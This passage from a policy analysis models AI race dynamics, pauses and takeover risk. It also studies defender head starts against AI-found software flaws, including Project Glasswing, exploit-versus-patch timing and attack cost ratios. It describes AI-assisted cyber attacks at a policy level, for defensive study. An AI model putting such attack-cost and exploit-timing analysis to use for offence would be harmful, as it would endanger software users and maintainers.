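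By comparison, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months of catch-up time and saves 4.8 points. This doesn't prove preventing copying is better than restricting chips, because the two changes differ in size and the model omits their costs. When the catch-up time is twice the raw lead, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months.

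All these percentages depend on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches F = 1, perhaps because that country can then defend the whole world. This is almost the reverse of first-arrival risk. Gan also tries assuming that each country remains dangerous until it reaches F = 1 itself.

| Policy | First arrival ends the danger | Each country runs its course |
|---|---|---|
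| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause by the leader | 29% | 94% |
| 24-month pause by both | 7% | 79% |
| Leader limits research to 5% of computing and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on the leader's risk | 97% | 99% |

After a 24-month mutual pause, the leader passes through the most dangerous levels with much more safety knowledge. The probability of catastrophe is 7% if the leader's success protects everyone, but 79% if the follower must pass through the same levels with half the safety learning. In the second case, the pause still removes roughly two thirds of the cumulative hazard, but the rest is large enough to make catastrophe likely. Better safety work by the follower would help more. If it learned as fast as the leader, the 94% in the table for a 12-month pause would fall to 62%.

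The monthly ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but it makes things worse overall because most of the delay comes late, when the systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. The AI Futures Project prefers late delay because advanced AI can then help with safety research. It would also relax its proposed ceiling if China sped up, which Gan's simulated leader doesn't do.

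The results depend on scenario judgements as much as on the equations. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% risk of an AI takeover at full speed as an example, and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also considers a full-speed risk of 25%, which gives a 28% risk if the two countries race. If every hazard shrinks in the same proportion, the catch-up time doesn't change, but the 7% and 79% for a mutual pause become about 1.4% and 28%, and halving diffusion lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points instead of 11.

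A lower risk can also make an agreement harder to keep, because racing is less frightening. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks in the game, an agreement is possible only for the first 0.1 months in the 25% case, or the first 5.3 months if inspections cost half as much. In the 75% case, the leader at first finds racing too dangerous to restart even if it catches the follower cheating, so threatening to restart doesn't deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and an agreement is then possible until month 10.4.

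The remaining risk also depends on the speed of AI progress. If going from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 26% instead of 7%, even when the first arrival ends the danger.

### When a larger lead makes a race more dangerous

In Gan's model, the follower develops AI the same way whether it is one month behind or six. In other models, a country's position in the race changes how much risk it takes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that the shared risk can fall when the follower catches up.

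In one model, two states gradually learn about a powerful technology, and each can deploy it at once or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying the most capable version it can build gives a state a better chance of winning but also a higher chance of a disaster that harms both. In one example, the chance of disaster is 11% for that version and 1% for a version one level below it. A laggard at the first level must accept the 11% risk if it deploys. Once it has caught up with a leader at the second level, it can deploy that same first-level version at a risk of 1%, so it no longer needs to take the larger risk.

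A gap is more dangerous than a tie only if the laggard's inferior technology has a reasonable chance of winning and losing would be nearly as bad for the laggard as the disaster. Stafford and colleagues call the second condition high enmity. If enmity is moderate or the technology is too weak, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race riskier. Delaying a rival could therefore make it give up or make it desperate. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the result as a general reason to widen or narrow gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

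An experiment supports their account of the laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when behind and less often when ahead. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of a simple game, and governments may behave differently.

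Stafford and colleagues also question whether sharing safety research always helps. In their example with low enmity, slightly reducing the disaster risk of the most capable version, to below about 17%, causes both states to deploy it at every stage. The overall risk rises even though each deployment is safer. Gan's estimate of the benefit of better safety work by the follower leaves out this change in deployment. With high enmity, the states may already be willing to deploy the most dangerous version, in which case making it safer reduces the risk.

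The effect of a lead also depends on what the rivals know about it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that differ in research ability and can each trade safety for speed. They call a race *decisive* if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. If both states know the difference in ability Δ, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/η, capped at 1, where η is enmity. When η is 0.9, the leader accepts a two-thirds chance of disaster if the difference is 0.3 and no chance of disaster if it is 0.9.

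A wider lead is safer in this model because a laggard can't win by luck, so a leader that is far ahead has no reason to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues give the laggard some chance of winning from behind, so a gap can be dangerous in their model. An analyst would need to know which assumption fits the technology before deciding whether a longer lag reduces the risk.

When the size of the lead is made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In one example, public knowledge is safer than secrecy in less decisive races and more dangerous in very decisive ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built up quickly. By 1961, the United States had learned that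 the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The space race illustrates the danger of public knowledge, as the launch of Sputnik revealed a close Soviet rival and the United States sped up its own satellite programme.

A country that stops also needs its rival to notice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, which could also stand for countries, that raise the risk of disaster as they advance. The danger ends only when both have stopped for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of technology, provided that a firm would eventually prefer to stop if its rival stood still. If detection is slow, neither may be willing to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome. Fast detection generally helps, but it can also encourage each side to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

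## How much do defenders gain from a head start?

In the simple hazard model, a year of delay prevented far more harm if defenders used it to halve the hazard, but the halving was an assumption. A *defender learning curve* replaces that assumption by relating the harm that attacks can still do to the time defenders have spent preparing.

### A simple learning curve

Let v stand for exposure, the harm that attacks can do as a share of what they could do to unprepared defenders. After L months of preparation:

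v(L) = v∞ + (v₀ − v∞)·e^(−L/τ)

Here v₀ is the exposure at the start, and v∞ is the part that remains however long defenders prepare. The constant τ is the time defenders take to remove about 63% of the exposure they can ever remove. The table uses v₀ = 1, v∞ = 0.3 and τ = 12 months.

| Months of preparation | Exposure left | Reduction from one more month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.056 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.034 |
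| 12 | 0.56 | 0.021 |
| 24 | 0.39 | 0.008 |
| 36 | 0.33 | 0.003 |

In the formula, each extra month of delay is worth less than the one before, which makes sense if defenders repair the easiest weaknesses first. But a real effort may start more slowly. If hospitals spend three months hiring staff before they repair anything, a short delay is worth less than the formula implies.

Only the months that defenders spend preparing count towards L. If the hospitals start four months into a six-month delay, their exposure falls to 0.89, compared with 0.72 if they start immediately. If they never start, it stays at 1 and the delay only postpones the attacks. As Toner argues, an early warning can also add months of preparation without any restriction on the capability's spread.

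The two constants have different consequences for policy. If exposure is still between 0.80 and 0.87 after a year of work, defenders may be slow (τ = 36 months gives 0.80) or close to the limit of what they can fix (v∞ = 0.8 gives 0.87). Two more years would reduce exposure to 0.56 in the first case but only to 0.81 in the second. A government deciding whether to extend a restriction would need to know which case it faced, and it might not be able to tell from the first year's results.

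### Learning before attacks or from them

Multiplying the hazard rate by v gives the hazard that defenders still face. The next table gives the probability of catastrophe under four assumptions about when defenders learn. It uses the earlier example of a danger that ends ten years from now, with a hazard of 2% a year against unprepared defenders.

| When defenders learn | No delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
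|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.1% | 17.3% | 16.5% |
| Only before attackers get the capability | 18.1% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| All the time, from today | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Only once attacks begin | 7.1% | 6.9% | 6.6% |

Delay looks most valuable if defenders stop improving on the day attackers get the capability. This assumption is odd but easy to make by accident, because simply plugging the length of the delay into the learning curve implies it. If defenders keep improving at the same pace throughout, a year's delay saves 1.4 percentage points instead of 8.6. The delay still helps because attackers miss the year in which defences are weakest, but defenders would have gained most of the protection without it.

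If defenders learn only from attacks, delay also postpones their learning, so they are unprepared whenever attackers arrive. Delay still reduces total harm slightly, but only because the end date is fixed, which leaves less time for attacks. Even this case is optimistic for a single catastrophe, since it assumes that defenders can learn something from smaller attacks first.

Bernardi and colleagues, who distinguish proactive from reactive adaptation, describe adaptation as a three-step cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses among possible responses, and then carries them out and measures whether they work. They call the capacity to keep doing this *resilience*. In the learning curve, a more resilient society would have a smaller τ. As an example of early preparation, they cite DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure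 before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Their example of a late response is smoking, which societies took decades to act on after people widely understood the harm.

They also recommend *staged release*, in which a developer gradually widens access to a system. This gives defenders time and lets the developer watch how people use the system while few have it. During the delay, defenders and the developer can learn on a smaller scale some of what they would otherwise have to learn from real attacks.

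Defenders may also learn in jumps. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe how the detection of secret nuclear programmes improved in bursts, each after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 led to broader powers for inspectors, and the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling network prompted better analysis of trade and shipping data. Between crises, promising tools can sit unused for years because of bureaucracy, commercial secrecy or states' concerns about sovereignty. If defenders learn this way, a delay helps them only if a jump happens during it. A restriction that works well might even postpone the next jump by preventing the crisis that would have caused it.

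### A race between patches and exploits

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) treats learning in software security as a race over individual flaws. It adapts an older model by Arora, Telang and Xu of how long to keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a patch. In the new version, the developer withholds an AI model instead of a flaw, and chooses how long only defenders can use it.

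The developer moves first by setting a window of W weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has the previous one. If W is zero, both have the new model from the start. The developer can also choose an embargo, which leaves both with the previous model. The defender and the attacker then each take one action a week for 48 weeks.

The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. The $1,000 attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 worked in much the same way. The chance that an attempt at a step succeeds depends on the player's AI model, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds. A failed attempt loses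 the player a week.

An attack on completely unprotected users does one unit of damage a week. The damage shrinks as users install the patch and reaches zero nine weeks after the patch ships. Landolt and colleagues base the nine weeks on a software-industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. Treating that average as the date by which everyone is protected favours the defender, because if installation rises evenly to 100% over 63 days, the average user is protected after about a month, or about half the industry average.

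The analysis solves the game by starting with the final week, working out each side's best action in every possible situation, and moving back one week at a time. It repeats this for every window and subtracts a cost for each week the developer withholds the model.

The success rates explain why a better model for both sides can help the attacker. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, and the expected time for one flaw is the sum of these averages over its steps. The attacker's times below exclude the route through a shipped patch.

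| AI models in use | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks and the attacker saves more than four and a half weeks. If only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the defender can ship the patch before the exploit is ready, though users still have to install the patch.

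In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is roughly the damage from one week of attacks on unprotected users. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer chain of steps. But the estimated success rates also shifted in the attacker's favour as the models improved. With GPT-4o's rates, the same calculation gives about 35 weeks for the defender and 39 for the attacker, so the longer chain alone did not put the defender behind.

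For Mythos Preview, the best window is 24 weeks. It reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, the same as when both sides use GPT-4o, and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, about a quarter of the loss. Keeping the attacker on the old model for the whole game would raise welfare by 3.75, so the first 24 weeks provide more than 90% of the possible gain. Further delay adds little, as in the simple learning curve. An embargo doesn't help in this way because it also deprives defenders of the new model.

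Landolt and colleagues did not measure the success rates. They had the language model GPT-5.1 estimate them from test results while playing five different experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. When they varied the rates within the range of the five estimates, having some window was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the release, with the highest figure for Mythos Preview. That is reassuring only if the spread among one model's five estimates is about as large as the real uncertainty in the rates.

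Landolt and colleagues also assume a penalty for delay of 0.05 units a week, which they chose from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the full 48 weeks. A higher penalty shortens the best window. They say their result supports early access for defenders but not a precise duration.

The number of flaws matters as much. The best window is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two, because the defender can work on only one at a time. The game becomes too large to solve with more than three flaws, but Mythos Preview found thousands. The model also assumes that attackers get no comparable system during the window, but GLM-5.3's weights appeared several weeks before 24 weeks had passed.

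Of the success rates, those for testing and writing patches affect the outcome most. A defender who found every flaw at the first attempt but wrote and tested patches at GPT-4o's rates would still take about 21 weeks per patch, twice as long as with Mythos Preview's rates at every step. Better tools for finding flaws therefore bring limited protection if people can't fix the flaws any faster.

### What happened after Project Glasswing

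Project Glasswing was a real example of a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders can use a model before its general release. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 7 April with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before.

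Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shows how much a well-organised defender can do. Its Firefox 150 release in April fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 yielded 22, a company figure quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*). Across all its releases and methods, it fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

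The better model was only part of the reason. Mozilla had already built a system around Opus 4.6 that searched for flaws, ran test cases to confirm them and removed duplicates, so it could switch to Mythos Preview quickly. More than 100 people contributed code. A defender with the same model but without that system, or without those people, would have learned more slowly.

Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, often lacked both. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's published counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

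| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In the almost 24 weeks between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take nearly four years. This estimate is probably too high, since some of the reports are duplicates or mistakes, many are recent, and Anthropic may not notice every patch. But new reports arrived much faster than maintainers patched flaws.

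Most candidates had not reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly, without that check. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the whole process. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and GitHub ran into the same problem. The two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

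In the first weeks of Glasswing, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses that repaired their own code moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. The value of τ therefore depends on who does the repairs, and a model that uses a single average for all defenders leaves out the wide difference between a large company and a volunteer.

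VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, including 15 added since September, while another count gives 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how the fixes were counted. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the higher figure includes every flaw for which maintainers had released a patch. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, so the public record covers the slowest part of the effort and omits much of the rest.

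VulnCheck's complaint about quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Every bad report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw, so a large number of AI findings can increase τ.

Even an accurate count of patches would not give v. Attackers usually need several Firefox flaws to take over a computer, so fixing one may block an attack or make no difference. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. A patch also protects only those who install it, and Anthropic's count does not include installations.

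Some of the best protection in Mozilla's account came from work done before the company had Mythos Preview. Its engineers had changed Firefox's design to block an entire type of weakness instead of repairing each case. The company's logs show that AI models tried many times to exploit that type of weakness and failed. In the learning curve, such a redesign lowers v∞, whereas repairing flaws faster only reduces τ.

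Attributing every Glasswing fix to the restriction would overstate its value, because defenders might have found some of the same flaws with public models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic has released too little data to explain why so few of the flaws had been patched. If he is right, early access gave defenders little that they couldn't have got from other models. Mozilla's increase from 22 flaws to 271 suggests a real advantage, though Mozilla also improved its search methods between the two counts. The fairest estimate would compare defenders who had early access with similar ones who used the best public model over the same months.

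Glasswing fits the argument from the game that the defender needs a lead, but it casts doubt on the 24-week figure. A partner that finds and repairs flaws in its own software may need less time. Volunteers with thousands of reports to read would need far more, and extra people to check reports and write patches would help them more than a longer window. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a planned shift in this direction, from finding flaws to fixing them and getting patches installed.

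### Thirty days of government access

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a much shorter period. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the order asks AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Tech Times (2026) adds in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* that participation is voluntary and the government has no authority under the arrangement to approve or block a release.

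If defenders used all 30 days, their exposure would fall to 0.94 under the learning curve with τ = 12 months, compared with 0.74 after 24 weeks. Patching times also suggest that 30 days brings only a small gain. Suppose a maintainer receives a report on the first day and ships a patch after two weeks. If installation then rises evenly over 63 days, only about a quarter of users have the patch when the 30 days end.

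Even this assumes that the people who maintain the software get access, but the order gives access to national security agencies for assessment. The agencies could still help by warning software makers and infrastructure operators about what they find, or by persuading a developer to wait longer. If they keep the results to themselves, the 30 days add nothing to L for everyone else.

The details remain hard to judge. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

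### Does biological defence have a similar curve?

The formula could describe biological defence, but the values for software would be a poor guide. A software company can copy a patch to every user at almost no cost, while protective equipment and vaccines require factories, deliveries and trained staff. If τ were five years and the other values were unchanged, a six-month delay would reduce exposure to only 0.93.

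Different measures would also follow different curves. Companies that sell synthetic DNA might be able to start screening orders within months. A stockpile that takes 18 months to deliver provides no protection after six months, unless a government ordered it a year before the delay began. A single smooth curve for the whole field would hide these jumps and overstate the protection gained from a short delay.

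The remaining exposure v∞ depends on how general the defence is. If there are as many possible biological attacks as Sotos fears, preparing for them one at a time would leave v∞ close to 1 for any realistic delay. Protective equipment and disease monitoring work against many pathogens, so they could lower v∞ much further if people have and use the equipment.

Early access to an AI model may help defenders less in biology than in software. Mythos Preview can find the same software flaws for a defender as for an attacker, and then help repair them. Much of the biological preparation that Toner recommends needs no AI, so defenders could start it without access to the model.

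## Does it matter how cheap attack is compared with defence?

The defender learning curve relates protection to months of preparation but leaves out money. Even well-prepared defenders can fall behind if attackers can add new attacks more cheaply than defenders can stop them. The *cost-exchange ratio* is what a defender must spend to cancel one more unit of an attacker's spending. Cancelling another $1 of attack spending costs $3 at a ratio of 3 and 50 cents at a ratio of 0.5.

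### A test for missile defence

American planners used the ratio of defence cost to attack cost to judge missile defences. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study for the Pentagon, estimated what the United States would have to spend to keep a given share of its industry intact as the Soviet Union added missiles. With shelters and interceptors alone, preserving 70% of industry would cost $260 million for each extra Soviet missile. The missile cost about $25 million, so the ratio was about 10. Preserving 80% raised the ratio to 20.

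The ratio for preserving 70% fell to 0.9 if the United States could also destroy Soviet missiles before launch, because the study assumed that three missiles shared each site. Soviet planners could raise it to 3 by putting one missile at each site.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said that new missile defences should be built only if they were "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to cost less than overcoming the addition. Otherwise, the Soviet Union would have a reason to build more missiles. Costlow (2022) objects in *A Curious Criterion* that nobody applies this test to other weapons. An aircraft carrier, for example, costs about $13 billion, far more than a weapon that could sink it. He also argues that the test ignores the value of what a defence protects. Spending $3 to stop an attack that costs $1 makes sense if the attack would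 have done $100 of damage.

Costlow is right that the cost ratio between attack and defence is not enough to show whether a defence is worth buying. The ratio matters for delay because it determines how much attack defenders can offset on a limited budget once a capability has spread.

### The ratio on the day a capability spreads

Suppose attackers will spend $100 million a year once they get a capability, defenders have $150 million a year, and the danger ends five years from now. At a ratio of 3, where it costs defenders $3 to cancel $1 of attack spending, they can cancel only half of the attack. At a ratio of 0.5, they can cancel all of it for $50 million a year. The table shows how much attack spending defenders fail to cancel before the danger ends.

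| Ratio when the capability spreads | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $250 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| 2 | $125 million | $100 million | $75 million |
| 1.5 or less | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Lowering the ratio from 3 to 2 helps defenders more than a two-year delay does. If the ratio stays at 3, the delay shortens the period of attack, but each remaining year is as bad as before. Defenders could save their budget during the delay, but each year's savings would cancel only another $50 million of attack, and only once.

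At a ratio of 0.5, defenders can keep up after the capability spreads, so they have less need for a delay. They may still need some time to put the defence in place. For example, if hospitals take six months to install a cheap protection, they will be vulnerable to attack until then.

### How far can a year of production move the ratio?

Supporters of Reagan's programme expected the ratio to improve. In 1985, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that costs change as technology does. An *experience curve* offers a way to estimate such a change. It assumes that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share whenever cumulative output, the number of units ever made, doubles. Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in 1936. In the notation of *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), the unit cost c depends on cumulative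 output z:

c = c₀·(z/z₀)^(−α)

Each doubling reduces the cost by 1 − 2^(−α), which is the *learning rate*. An α of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%.

Suppose a defence has a ratio of 3 and a learning rate of 20%, and defenders have made 1,000 units. If they make another 7,000 during a year's delay, cumulative output doubles three times and the unit cost falls to 51% of what it was. The ratio drops to 1.5, almost low enough for the defence to cancel all the attack in the example. With a learning rate of 10%, it would drop only to 2.2.

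Attackers' costs also fall during the year. If they fall to a share a of their original level, then:

New ratio = old ratio × (1 − learning rate)^doublings / a

The table applies this to a starting ratio of 3 and a learning rate of 20%.

| Early defensive production | Attackers' costs unchanged | Attackers' costs fall by 25% | Attackers' costs halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| One doubling | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
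| Three doublings | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Five doublings | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If attackers' costs halve, defenders need three doublings of production just to keep the ratio roughly the same. That production is still useful, because without it the ratio would reach 6.

For some attacks, no realistic amount of production would make defence as cheap as attack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a research estimate that hiding new flaws in patches submitted to software projects costs about a thousandth as much as defending against them. If the cost of defence fell by 20% with each doubling of output, it would take 31 doublings, or about two billion times the original output, to match the cost of attack.

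Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*) tested experience-curve forecasts on 51 products and found that their method worked reasonably well. But forecasts that simply extended the fall in cost over time tended to do about as well, because cumulative output usually grows at a steady rate. This makes it hard to tell whether costs fall because of production or just with time. If production lowers costs, a delay lowers the ratio only if someone pays for early production.

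The Second World War helps separate the two explanations, because battlefield needs determined how much the United States produced. Output of one Ford armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied wartime data that included costs for more than 500 products. They attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a general trend over time, with large differences between products. If that split held in the example, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 2.1 without early production, and early production would lower it further to 1.5.

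### When both sides spend more

The ratio can also change because both sides increase their efforts. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a system with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is:

S = A·(N − D)/N

To keep S constant, the defender must find (N − D)/A more flaws for each extra flaw the attacker finds. If finding a flaw costs both sides the same, (N − D)/A is also the cost-exchange ratio. The table assumes 100 flaws.

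| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 |
| 80 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.11 |

When attacker and defender have each found only a few of the flaws in a piece of software, they have rarely found the same ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing investment to favour attack at first and defence later, both in the search for software flaws and in ground invasions.

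The value of a head start therefore depends on how much effort each side then puts into finding flaws. If each side would otherwise find 20 flaws, a head start that lets the defender find 20 more reduces the attacker's useful flaws from 16 to 12. If each would otherwise find 80, the same head start reduces them from 16 to zero.

The effect of a restriction also depends on whether it holds back both sides. If attackers and defenders improve together from finding 20 flaws to finding 80, the number of flaws attackers can use rises from 16 to 25 before returning to 16. Restricting both sides only postpones that peak. If defenders reach 80 first, the number falls to 4 and then rises to 16 as attackers catch up, without ever reaching 25.

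Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New code helps the attacker, and if it adds flaws faster than defenders can find them, defenders never reach the favourable end of the table. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, distinguish between finite and growing sets of attacks on AI systems. Defenders eventually block every attack in a finite set if each one always has some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates don't undo those repairs. If the set keeps growing, defenders may eventually block each attack without ever having all of them blocked at once.

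Missile defence, too, probably never reaches the point where growth on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with enough interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If each missile is met by one interceptor that stops it 80% of the time, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce two hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 20.

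Project Glasswing gives some evidence about which end of the table large software companies belong at. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) compares firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change.

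Mosk takes the lower share to mean that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. However, the share would also fall if defenders found many flaws that attackers would never have used, which would prevent no attacks. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. If that is true for these companies, they are still near the top of the table, where more effort on both sides helps attackers.

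Early access also changed where independent researchers looked for flaws. Those who had worked only on the code of firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. If attackers moved in the same way, some of the attacks that the large firms prevented would hit weaker targets instead, and the ratio would be worse for society than for those firms.

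### What AI attacks and patches cost

AISI's cyber tests show the price of one part of an attack, using the AI model. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, trailed by less than half a year, so the price of the same work fell by 60% in the first case and 98% in the second within that time.

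The cost of a successful attack depends on how often runs succeed as well as on the price of each run. None of these models completed the simulated attack, and V4-Pro, the cheapest, made the least progress. If a $1.19 run succeeded once in a hundred attempts, each success would cost $119 on average, more than an $85 run that always worked. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual computing costs may have differed from the advertised prices. The figures also leave out the attacker's labour, the cost of getting into a network and the risk of arrest.

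Defenders can buy the same models as attackers at the same prices, so cheaper AI changes the ratio of defence cost to attack cost only if one side depends on AI more than the other. Suppose an attack needs $1 of AI, while stopping it needs $1 of AI and $2 of human work. The ratio is 3. If the price of AI halves, the attack costs 50 cents and the defence $2.50, so the ratio rises to 5. If the price falls by 98%, as it did between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, the ratio rises to about 100. The increase is smaller if the attacker also needs human work. If half of the attacker's original $1 pays for people, the ratio can't rise above 4 even if AI becomes free.

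*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and defence on the same software. The tests used 25 real systems with 40 known flaws, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Eight AI agents tried to find flaws, exploit flaws that were described to them, and patch those same flaws. An agent's cost per success is its spending on tokens divided by its success rate. The final column of the table divides the cost of a successful patch by the cost of a successful exploit.

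| Agent | Successful exploits | Successful patches | Patch cost / exploit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% | 0.7 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 37.5% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 55% | 50% | 6.4 |

Patching cost more than exploiting for six of the eight agents. With o3, whether patching cost more depended on the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex's code-editing tools helped it more with patches than with attacks. These models are from early 2025, so the exact ratios of patching cost to exploiting cost are out of date, but the result suggests that better defensive tools can lower the ratio without a better model.

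The dollar values in *BountyBench* are less useful for this purpose. The agents patched flaws worth $69,508 in rewards and found flaws worth $9,700, but these totals add up all eight agents and count some flaws several times. The reward a company pays for help with a flaw may also be far less than an attacker could gain from the flaw or the damage an attack would do.

### From a patch to a protected user

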